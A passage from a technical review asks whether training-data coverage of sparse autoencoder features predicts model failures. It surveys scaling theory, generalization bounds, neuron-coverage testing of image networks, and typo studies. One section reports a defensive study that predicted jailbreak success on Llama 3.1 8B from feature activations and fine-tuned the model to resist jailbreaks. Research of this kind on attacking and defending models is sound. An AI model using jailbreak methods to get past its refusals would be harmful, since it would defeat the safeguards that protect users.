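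Liu and colleagues generate new examples at every training step, so even a rare feature eventually appears many times. Their results therefore concern a shortage of space rather than of examples. Their network is also still forming its features, which a language model does mostly in pre-training. A feature that is common in pre-training and missing only from a small post-training set should already have space in the model.

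### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, which they call quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) divides the theory into three hypotheses: networks learn separate computations that reduce the loss, they learn the most useful ones first, and the frequency of use falls as a power law along this order. The frequency of the i-th quantum is then proportional to 1/i^α for some fixed α. If α is 2, the tenth quantum is used a hundredth as often as the first.

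If each missing quantum adds to the loss in proportion to its use, a model that has learned the first n still has a loss of about

Σ 1/i^α over all i > n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^(α − 1)

for α above 1. The total loss then falls smoothly, even though each skill may appear suddenly. At any point in training, the skills still missing are the ones the model would use least. Michaud and colleagues used gradients, which show how a change in each parameter would affect the loss, to sort a language model's behaviour into skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies roughly follow the power law their theory predicts.

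According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory also assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. A skill used once in 100,000 examples would then take 100 times as long to learn as one used once in 1,000. With this assumption, the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts the same rate of improvement with model size as with training, which seems closer to published results. One would expect this if skills were learned one after another, each in about the same time. A rare skill would then start being learned later but would take no longer to learn.

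The theory doesn't apply directly to coverage, because a quantum is a computation and an SAE feature is a direction in the activations. A feature for French might contribute to translation, grammar and geography, so its frequency need not match that of any one skill. The order in which a model learns skills also depends on how much each one improves its predictions. A model may learn a rare skill that greatly improves a few predictions before a common one that slightly improves many. Counting activations measures how often a feature is active, but not how much it improves predictions.

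### Which features need to overlap

A model may perform a skill perfectly on its training data and still fail at it on different data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red. The classifier could learn to tell cats from dogs, or learn a rule that does this when the pixel is red but gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data equally well.

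Aaronson and colleagues prefer sparse rules, meaning rules that depend on few features. Let f be the true rule and h the rule the model learns, and suppose that each uses at most k of the n available features. Let A be the set of features that at least one of the two rules uses. To measure how well the training data represent the test data on A, the researchers use the ratio

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of Pr_train(E) / Pr_test(E)

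over all events E that involve only features in A and have a probability of at least ε in the test data. Their theorem applies if ρ(ε) is at least some positive number r and the number of training examples, N, satisfies

N ≥ K × (v + k log n)/(rε) × log(1/(δrε))

K is a constant, and v is the VC dimension of the possible rules on k features, which is the largest number of examples those rules can label in every possible way. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that fits all the training examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test data. The training and test data can differ in any way outside A.

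For example, suppose ε and δ are both 0.05, and the worst event makes up 5 per cent of the test data but only 0.1 per cent of the training data. Then r is 0.02, and the theorem requires about 83 times as many examples as it would if the training and test data matched exactly on A. A factor of 50 comes from dividing by r, and the rest comes from the larger logarithm. If the event never occurs in training, r must be zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

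Covering features outside A should therefore make no difference. A developer who adds recipes to a toxicity dataset gains nothing from covering cookery features if neither the true rule nor the learned one uses them. Li and colleagues filter features for relevance, which fits this reasoning, but they judge relevance only by whether a feature matters to the task. The theorem also requires overlap on the features the trained model uses. For example, the filter excluded a feature for the word "According". If that word happened to appear only in harmless training requests, a model might treat it as a sign of harmlessness and miss toxic requests that contain it. The feature would then belong to A, but the developer could discover this only after training.

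Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the value of sparsity with United States census data. They trained models on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on Texans. Using about 100 of the 711 available columns gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on higher and lower earners) of 86.8 per cent in Texas. Using about 700 columns reduced it to 77.3 per cent, although accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changed. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. This is an association, since the researchers did not know which columns the true rule uses.

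The theorem covers yes-or-no classification with a known list of features, which is much simpler than generating text. Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that depend on a few directions in the input, which is closer to how SAEs describe a model. They also extend both results to cases where no rule fits the data perfectly.

### The error bound behind coverage

Li and colleagues start from a different bound. In their theorem, "error" means the gap between a model's expected loss on the target task and its average loss on the training data, so a model that does equally badly on both has an error of zero. If C is the largest possible loss, then

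error ≤ 2C × TV(P, Q) + sampling error

where P is the distribution of target texts and Q the distribution that produces the training texts. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. The sampling error arises because the training set is a finite sample from Q.

They next use Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

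TV(P, Q) ≤ √(½ × (KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) + ε_cond))

P_Z and Q_Z are the distributions of feature activations that the two kinds of text produce. ε_cond measures how much the texts still differ when their activations are the same. It can be large even if P_Z and Q_Z match exactly, because many different texts can produce the same activations. Synthesising data to match the features does not directly reduce ε_cond. Li and colleagues try to limit it by including excerpts of real text in their prompts.

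Li and colleagues introduce coverage only after another simplification. They replace each distribution of activations with a list of the features that ever become active and weight every feature on a list equally, which removes all information about how often each feature activates. The KL divergence between these lists is infinite if any target feature is missing from the other list and zero if the lists are identical.

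A single feature shows how much this matters. Suppose it is active in 10 per cent of target texts and is either on or off, with nothing else differing between the two sets of texts. At a training rate of 0.1 per cent, the KL divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.37

| Training texts with the feature | Covered | KL divergence | Pinsker bound on TV | True TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
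| 0% | No | Infinite | None | 0.100 |
| 0.1% | Yes | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.099 |
| 5% | Yes | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 10% | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising a missing feature's rate from zero to 0.1 per cent makes it covered but reduces the true distance by only 0.001. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 10 per cent removes the rest of the distance but leaves coverage unchanged. The first few examples could still be the most valuable if a model learns quickly from them, but the bound does not account for how quickly a model learns.

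Total variation also includes differences that are irrelevant to the task. If every training text ended with a full stop and no target text did, the distance would be 1. The bound would then be at least 2C, which exceeds the largest possible gap and so gives no information. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem could still apply, provided neither the true rule nor the learned one used the full stop.

Another bound points in the opposite direction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, limit a model's expected loss with a term that grows with

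P log(em/P)

where P is now the number of distinct features active anywhere in the data, m is the dictionary size and e is about 2.718. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, increasing P from 10,000 to 20,000 raises this quantity from about 28,800 to 43,700. Data that activates more features therefore weakens the guarantee. The two bounds don't contradict each other, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal evaluate a fixed model on new data, while Li and colleagues choose data for training.

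### Recombining familiar features

A gap in the data may also be harmless if a model can combine things it has learned separately. Elhage and colleagues note that representing features as separate directions may help a model generalise to inputs far from its training examples. A later layer that responds to one direction can respond the same way whatever else is active.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on questions in Welsh and questions about refunds, but never on a Welsh question about refunds. Let a be 1 for Welsh and 0 otherwise, let b be 1 for refunds and 0 otherwise, and suppose some part of the correct response has the form

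y = y₀ + βa + γb + θab

The training data determine y₀, β and γ but contain no information about θ, because ab is zero in every example. If the language affects only the wording and the topic affects only the content, θ is zero and the model can add the two effects it has already learned. If Welsh customers have different refund rights, θ is not zero and the model needs examples of the combination. A large dictionary with a separate feature for Welsh refund questions would list that feature as missing in both cases.

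Aaronson and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee for such a combination if it makes up at least a share ε of the test data. The theorem's condition is about how features in A occur together, so covering each one separately is not enough. A model may still handle the combination correctly, but predicting this requires an extra assumption, such as that training favours rules that add the features' separate effects.

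The way a model stores features can also prevent it from recombining them. In Elhage and colleagues' smallest example, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. When both are active with a strength of 1, they cancel, and the network recovers neither. Their toy networks tend to store features this way if the features never occur together in training, so the networks can be worst at handling the combinations missing from their data. A language model has thousands of dimensions and can keep most pairs of directions nearly at right angles, so complete cancellation is probably uncommon.

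Theory therefore predicts that a model will recombine features successfully when it represents each one well, their directions barely overlap and the correct response is the sum of their separate effects. These conditions can make up for a combination of common features missing from the training data, but not for a rare feature that the model has learned badly.

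## What neuron coverage showed in the testing of neural networks

Researchers tried to predict failures from internal coverage years before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models. They took the idea from software testing, where developers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. If no test runs a line, a bug in it can go unnoticed. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, which researchers studied mostly between 2017 and 2022 and mostly on image models.

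Neuron coverage describes the inputs used to test a finished model, whereas feature coverage describes its training data. Neuron coverage also counts single neurons instead of directions learned by an SAE. A neuron that stays inactive during testing shows only that the tests did not exercise it. The early studies are still relevant to the dataset and repair claims because many researchers then retrained models on the test inputs they had generated.

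### DeepXplore and DeepGauge

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage because code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of every network they tested but activated fewer than 34 per cent of the neurons in any of them. If N is the set of neurons, T the test suite and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, then

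neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where t is the threshold. Researchers often rescale the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1 before applying it. As with feature coverage, the threshold matters a great deal. In an example from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, the same activations of a six-neuron network give a coverage of 67 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent at 0.75.

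DeepXplore is also a method for generating tests. It starts with an input that several networks classify in the same way, such as a photograph of a red car, and changes it step by step to increase

(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (one chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that is not yet active)

The first two terms favour inputs on which the networks disagree, which means at least one is probably wrong, and the third raises coverage. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks this way. For example, one driving network steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

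They also tested what the coverage term contributed by setting λ₂ to 0 in three runs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Run | Coverage without the term | Coverage with it | Disagreements without the term | Disagreements with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

The coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues argue that the raw number is a poor measure, since many disagreements can share one cause, and that the term made the images more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance between each generated image and its original, which shows how much the images changed rather than how many kinds of error they revealed.

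DeepXplore also retrained three digit classifiers on 100 generated images each. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more than with the same number of random images or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. This comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage either, because DeepXplore also searched for images on which the models disagreed.

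In 2018, Ma and others proposed finer criteria under the name DeepGauge. Most of them start from the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, define them as follows:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | With each neuron's range divided into k equal sections, the share of all sections that the test inputs reach |
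| Neuron boundary coverage | The share of the regions above and below the neurons' ranges that the test inputs reach |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | The share of neurons that exceed the top of their range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | The share of neurons that are ever among the k strongest in their layer |
| Top-k neuron patterns | The number of different combinations of strongest neurons across the layers |

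Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and three test inputs produce outputs of 1, 3 and 12. With k set to 5, the first two outputs cover two of the five sections. The third is above the training range, so it covers one of the two outer regions.

A related measure, surprise adequacy, is higher the less a test input's activations resemble those of the training data. It is the closest of these early measures to the idea that rarely activated features are a sign that a model may fail.

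### Correlations with robustness and faults

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each classifier with three methods for producing adversarial examples and retrained it separately on the examples from each method, which gave 100 models including the originals. One measure of robustness they used was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an input must change before the model's answer changes.

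They measured correlation with Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, one checks whether the model with the higher coverage is also the more robust. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29, so the model with higher coverage was more robust in only about 36 to 42 per cent of pairs. Across all the criteria, the only positive correlation was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

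These figures are weak evidence about the quality of test suites. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every model trained on a given dataset, so coverage varied only because the models did, and a network's design could affect both its coverage and its robustness. In a more relevant second analysis, they compared how much the adversarial examples raised coverage with how much retraining on such examples improved robustness, and found no positive correlation for any criterion.

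Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the test suites instead. They added a term to two standard attack methods that rewards more even activity across the neurons in a layer, and so raises coverage. With different settings they generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, which classified digits or photographs or chose steering angles for a car. They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of a suite, obtaining 64 results for each:

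| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Success in making the model fail | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

This is better evidence against using coverage as a target, since Harel-Canada and colleagues raised it deliberately. They conclude that pursuing neuron coverage can sacrifice other things testers want, not that it is useless.

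Both studies relied on adversarial attacks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports the Spearman correlation between coverage and the number of faults for 210 combinations of model, dataset, coverage criterion and test-suite size. Significant positive correlations were rare, and no criterion showed them consistently.

### Retraining on high-coverage inputs

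Yan and colleagues came closest to testing whether the coverage of training data predicts how models generalise. Using eight models and three datasets, they generated images that reached different levels of coverage, retrained the models on them and measured accuracy on adversarial examples. Training sets with higher coverage did not consistently produce better models. Retraining on coverage-guided images made a model more robust to the method that had generated them, but not to PGD, a standard attack that follows the gradient of the model's loss. Training a model against PGD did not protect it from the coverage-guided method.

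*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated this work with a larger network, ResNet-56, and a set of satellite images. Gradient-based generation again found significantly more failures than coverage-guided generation (p < 0.001). Examples that raised coverage were not significantly better for retraining than examples that did not. The study could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

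The cleanest comparison for the repair claim comes from Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*. They trained YOLOv3, a network that locates objects in images, to find people in crowds. They then altered other images, either with ordinary changes such as brightness and cropping or with an adversarial attack, and collected those on which performance fell sharply. For some models they kept all of these images for retraining. For others they kept an image only if it also raised coverage. The figures below are average relative improvements over the original model:

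| Alterations in the added images | Test images | With the coverage condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage condition had no clear further benefit. Models retrained with the condition scored slightly lower in most rows, but this is not good evidence that it did harm. For each kind of alteration, Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained only two models without the condition, and one such pair differed by 10 points on adversarial images. The condition also excludes some images that would otherwise qualify, so it may have left fewer for retraining.

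### Why coverage rose without finding more faults

One reason is that high coverage can be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and notes that errors remain to be found after coverage reaches 100 per cent. High coverage is harder to reach when a neuron needs a higher activation to count as covered. When Pei and colleagues set this threshold at 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 58 to 84 per cent of the neurons in their three classifiers of handwritten digits. But raising the threshold does not make the uncovered neurons any more relevant to failure.

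Yan and colleagues point out another difference between neuron coverage and code coverage: a newly run line of code exercises a new piece of functionality, whereas a network's behaviour may depend on the whole pattern of activations. DeepXplore gives the example of a network that might mistake a face for a car only when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both strongly active, as in a picture of a clown. A photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would together cover both neurons without revealing the error.

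Coverage criteria divide a network's activations into regions, and *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found adversarial examples throughout them. Reaching a new region therefore does little to help find adversarial examples. The paper attributes earlier successes mostly to the search for adversarial inputs that ran alongside the search for coverage. DeepXplore's results without the coverage term fit this explanation.

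Pursuing coverage can also make tests less useful. Coverage-guided methods usually altered images more visibly than gradient-based attacks, and Yan and colleagues compare the altered images to invalid program inputs. A failure on such an image may not matter in practice.

Finally, a programmer who finds a fault can correct the faulty line and leave the rest of the program alone, but retraining a neural network to fix a fault may change the whole network. Dong and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason why gains in coverage did not lead to gains in robustness.

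### Attempts to improve the measure

Some researchers responded that neuron coverage counted the wrong things. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) based coverage on how much each part of a network matters to its decisions. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) based it on paths through the network. To find an input's path, they start with the score of the predicted class and work backwards through the layers, dividing the score among neurons according to their contributions. The largest contributors in each layer form the input's critical path. They then group similar paths from the training data, and a test input adds coverage if its path, or the activity along it, differs enough from that of its group.

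These paths matter to the network's decisions, since switching off their neurons changed 98.9 per cent of predictions on average. To test whether path coverage responds to faults, Xie and colleagues took 1,000 test images and replaced between 1 and 10 per cent of them with images the network got wrong. Path coverage rose with the number of errors more reliably than older criteria did. One version also correlated with the spread of predicted classes, at an average of 0.61 in suites of 100 images and 0.87 in suites of 500. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which images were errors, so the experiment does not show that maximising path coverage would uncover new ones.

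In 2023, Yuan and others proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which uses the distribution of outputs in each layer and needs no threshold. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLC = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself, and cov is the covariance of their outputs. The values for all layers are then added together. NLC did better than older criteria in its proponents' experiments, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, show that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure.

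Adding tests can lower NLC because the score depends on the variance of neuron outputs. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and others avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, and a single layer can dominate the total.

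Kim and colleagues also object to Yuan and others' evaluation, which assumed that a suite of adversarial examples should score higher than an ordinary test set because it reveals more faults. A suite of only unusual cases may find many faults and still leave most of a network's normal behaviour untested. This objection also limits what the negative studies show, since coverage could fairly measure how thorough a test suite is without predicting how many attacks succeed. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still be useful for guiding test generation, and they do not fault the design of Yuan and others' experiments on this use.

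### What carries over to sparse features

Feature coverage avoids the faults that Kim and colleagues found in NLC. It has a maximum if the count includes only features in the anchor set, adding data never lowers it, and the order of the examples does not affect it. The frequency-weighted version can fall when data is added, because examples that do not activate a feature reduce the share of examples that do.

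Feature coverage shares other weaknesses of neuron coverage. Counting features one at a time misses combinations, as with the clown's red nose, unless the dictionary has a feature for the combination. A low threshold can bring most datasets close to full coverage, so that the score no longer separates good datasets from bad ones. Data written to activate particular features may also become unnatural, as the images did. The experiments without a coverage term or condition are a useful model for testing feature coverage, because they show whether coverage adds anything to a method that already works.

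The negative results may not apply to feature coverage. SAE features match recognisable patterns more often than neurons do, and Li and colleagues count only the features relevant to the task, whereas neuron coverage includes every neuron. Most of the early studies also defined failure as vulnerability to adversarial examples, while developers who use feature coverage mainly want to know how models handle ordinary inputs on unfamiliar subjects. Features may still not predict failure better than neurons do, and only direct tests of whether inputs with rare features fail more often can settle that.

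Training data, unlike test inputs, also affects what a model learns, so a model may do badly on a subject because it never saw examples of it in training. Yan and colleagues did vary the training data, but they did so by adding altered copies of existing images, which doesn't introduce a new subject the way the first questions about braille books would for the library's model.

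## Whether inputs that activate rare features fail more often

To test directly whether inputs that activate rare features fail more often, researchers need to know how often each input's features were active in the training data and whether the model handled that input correctly. Hardly anyone has collected both. Some researchers compare groups of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and others predict individual errors from features without considering how rare those features are.

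### Typos in text that had none

Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find inputs unlike their training data. Suresh and colleagues avoid this problem with their small model, an eight-layer version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters, trained only on simple stories. GPT-4 wrote the stories, so they should contain almost no typos.

The researchers took 50 stories from outside the training data and put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words. A typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one close to it on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation. These typos don't change a word's length, and the model reads one character at a time, so they could not add tokens. If they had, misspelled text might have activated more features simply because it was longer.

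The number of distinct active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. At layer 6, it was nearly 30 per cent higher when every word had a typo than when none did. Suresh and colleagues do not break this count down by feature frequency, so it does not show how many of the extra features were rare.

The test also requires an SAE with a sparsity penalty. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of features for each token, like the one Li and colleagues use, cannot activate more features for a strange token.

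### The energy score

To measure how unfamiliar a single input is, Suresh and colleagues combine features and reconstruction error in an energy score:

energy(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first part is the reconstruction error divided by s, its median on the SAE's training data. In the second part, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. The logarithm gives rarer features more weight:

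| Share of training examples (p) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 |

A feature that is 100 times rarer than another therefore counts only about three times as much, and a difference in strength can easily outweigh this. A feature with p = 0.1 and a strength of 4 adds 8.8 to the score, while one with p = 0.001 and a strength of 1 adds 6.9. An input can also score highly because it activates many fairly common features or because the SAE reconstructs it badly. So a link between high energy and failure would not show that rarity was responsible.

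Suresh and colleagues intend the two parts of the score to be on a similar scale, but they do not report them separately. If they applied the formula as written, the first part would be about 1 for typical training text, so nearly all of the average score of 527.9 for clean stories would have to come from the features.

| Text given to the small model | Average energy |
|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 |
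| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

The order is plausible, since Shakespeare's English is further from simple modern stories than recent poetry is. Suresh and colleagues also compared the score with two established measures. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token, and Mahalanobis distance is how far an activation lies from the training average, allowing for how much activations normally vary. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve for telling misspelled stories from clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

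| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Energy does best, but Mahalanobis distance comes close without using a dictionary of features at all.

The results barely changed when the researchers retrained the SAE from three random starting points. The score adds up contributions from the whole dictionary, so differences in individual features between runs matter less. For the same reason, a high score indicates that an input is unusual but doesn't identify a particular gap in the training data.

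### Accuracy on misspelled questions

Suresh and colleagues next added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They left numbers alone, because changing a digit could make a mathematics question impossible to answer. Even a few typos reduced accuracy:

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.01% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.10% | 74.85% |
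| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.26% | 86.45% |

Llama was the only one of the three models whose activations the researchers could examine. As the typo rate rose, the number of active features at layer 19 increased and accuracy fell.

Llama may have seen some MMLU questions in training, and typos could make memorised answers harder to recall. The researchers therefore repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models have already seen. With typos in 75 per cent of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent, while the number of active features rose by up to 10.2 per cent. Accuracy had fallen by 15.7 points on the original test, at a much lower typo rate, compared with 7.4 points here. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, although the questions also differ in other ways.

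These results are averages at each typo rate, so anything that changes steadily as typos increase will correlate with accuracy. The extra features might cause the errors, or typos might cause both by making questions harder to read. A stronger test would check whether, among questions with the same typo rate, the model fails more often on those that activate more extra features, or rarer ones. Suresh and colleagues do not report this comparison.

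### Fine-tuning on high-energy examples

They tested whether high-energy examples are more useful for training. They sorted misspelled stories by energy into ten equal-sized groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small model on each group. The training loss excluded the misspelled positions, so the model learned to read typos without learning to write them. They then tested every copy on the same set of misspelled stories, drawn from all ten groups.

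With scores from layer 6, copies trained on examples above the 70th percentile finished with a loss more than 3 per cent lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. High-energy examples also needed only two-thirds as many training steps to reach the loss that the lowest tenth achieved. The table gives results for stories with typos in 80 per cent of words, with each loss as a percentage of the loss for the same measure's lowest group:

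| Group used for training | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Fourth tenth | 98.12 | 98.73 | 99.97 |
| Seventh tenth | 96.84 | 98.14 | 99.69 |
| Highest tenth | 97.08 | 98.43 | 99.92 |

Energy separates more useful examples from less useful ones better than the other measures. The percentages do not show which measure finds the best examples, because each column's percentages are relative to its own starting point.

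The largest gain came from examples in the seventh decile of scores, not the highest. In the model's middle layers, the losses formed more of a U shape, and training on the middle groups helped most. Perhaps the strangest examples have too little in common with other misspelled text. A developer who added the highest-scoring examples would therefore not always choose the best ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with five groups and found only small gains, probably because its training data already contained many typos. The method is therefore less useful for large models, at least for errors as common as typos.

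The experiment shows which examples helped the model learn, but Suresh and colleagues do not report how badly the model did on each group before fine-tuning, so the results are better evidence about repair than about failure. The model might have predicted high-energy stories worst, or those stories might have contained a wider variety of typos.

### Predicting individual failures

Suresh and colleagues come closer to testing the failure claim by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They gave 9,938 of these to Llama 3.1 8B, and a second language model judged that 4,571 had succeeded. Successful jailbreaks activated more features at the final token of the prompt than unsuccessful ones did. A classifier that used only the number of extra active features correctly identified 67.4 per cent of successful prompts and 68.0 per cent of unsuccessful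 ones.

This test compares individual prompts, and the feature count helps somewhat in predicting which will succeed. But the classifier did not use the features' rarity, and more elaborate prompts might both activate more features and succeed more often.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreaks would produce feature strengths closer to the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46 to 7 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09 per cent. They used the same method to improve answers about speech transcripts with many recognition errors, this time moving the features closer to those produced by the clean text. Accuracy rose from 49.45 to 58.33 per cent on the transcripts, but it also rose from 59.97 to 67.88 per cent on the clean text, so most of the improvement did not depend on the text being unfamiliar.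 Neither experiment isolated rare features.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), predicted failures from the features of the prompt alone. The researchers asked Gemma 2B to summarise 1,006 articles and used another model to score how much each summary departed from its source. They fitted a linear model to the strongest activation of each feature in the article. At layer 11, the linear model explained 27 per cent of the variation in scores on articles not used to fit it, and it correctly classified scores as above or below the median 73 per cent of the time. At layer 18, it did no better than chance. The linear model could use any features, common or rare, and the researchers did not test whether the useful ones were rare.

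In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) predict the errors of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained a small network to recognise errors from the 300 strongest features of each image, then fine-tuned the SAE to make its features more useful for this task. Given a random error and a random correct answer, the method picked out the error 93.9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 81.4 per cent on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs. A version that used CLIP's activations without an SAE did worse.

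When CLIP was wrong, features specific to an object's class were weaker, and ambiguous or style-related features were stronger. A rarity score could miss this sign of failure because it adds up active features, and part of the sign is that expected features are weak or absent.

Single features seem to predict errors much less well than combinations of activations do. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined 24,576 features in GPT-2 and found that only 307 correlated significantly with whether the model's answers were correct. No single feature explained as much as 6 per cent of the variance, while a linear combination of the model's activations explained more than 35 per cent. A list of rare features might therefore be a poor guide to errors even if rarity had some effect.

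### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other researchers use sparse features to recognise out-of-distribution inputs without measuring whether the model fails on them. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026). They trained SAEs on several layers of a classifier and calculated the average feature strengths for each class in its training data. For each new image, they computed the cosine similarity between the image's features and the average for the class the classifier predicted. They then averaged the similarity over the layers and treated images with a low value as out-of-distribution.

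With a vision transformer, the method averaged an area under the ROC curve of 92.4 (out of 100) on datasets containing new kinds of image, compared with 89.4 for the best of seven other methods. With an older type of network, ResNet-50, its lead was only 0.3 points. Results for the vision transformer ranged from 72.6 on the hardest dataset to 98.6 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs.

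If an image shows something outside the classifier's classes, any label the classifier gives it is wrong, so detecting the image also detects a failure. But the classifier may still correctly label a blurred photograph of a familiar dog. Ma and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs are more likely to cause errors but do not always do so. The method also does not account for how rare a feature is, so an image could score as unfamiliar because it activates common features that belong to another class.

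*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. It tracks which features are active from layer to layer to detect subjects outside a language model's intended use, and it uses feature frequency only to decide which features to leave out.

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that harder inputs produce sparser activations, which seems to contradict the finding that unfamiliar text activates more features. They measured the share of an activation's total squared size that comes from its largest entries, such as the top 10 per cent. In Qwen2.5 7B, this share rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems. In other Qwen models, it also rose when the researchers added wrong options to multiple-choice questions or lengthened the context. Training may explain these results, because in a small model they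 trained from scratch, activations became more spread out for patterns the model had mastered and stayed concentrated for unfamiliar ones.

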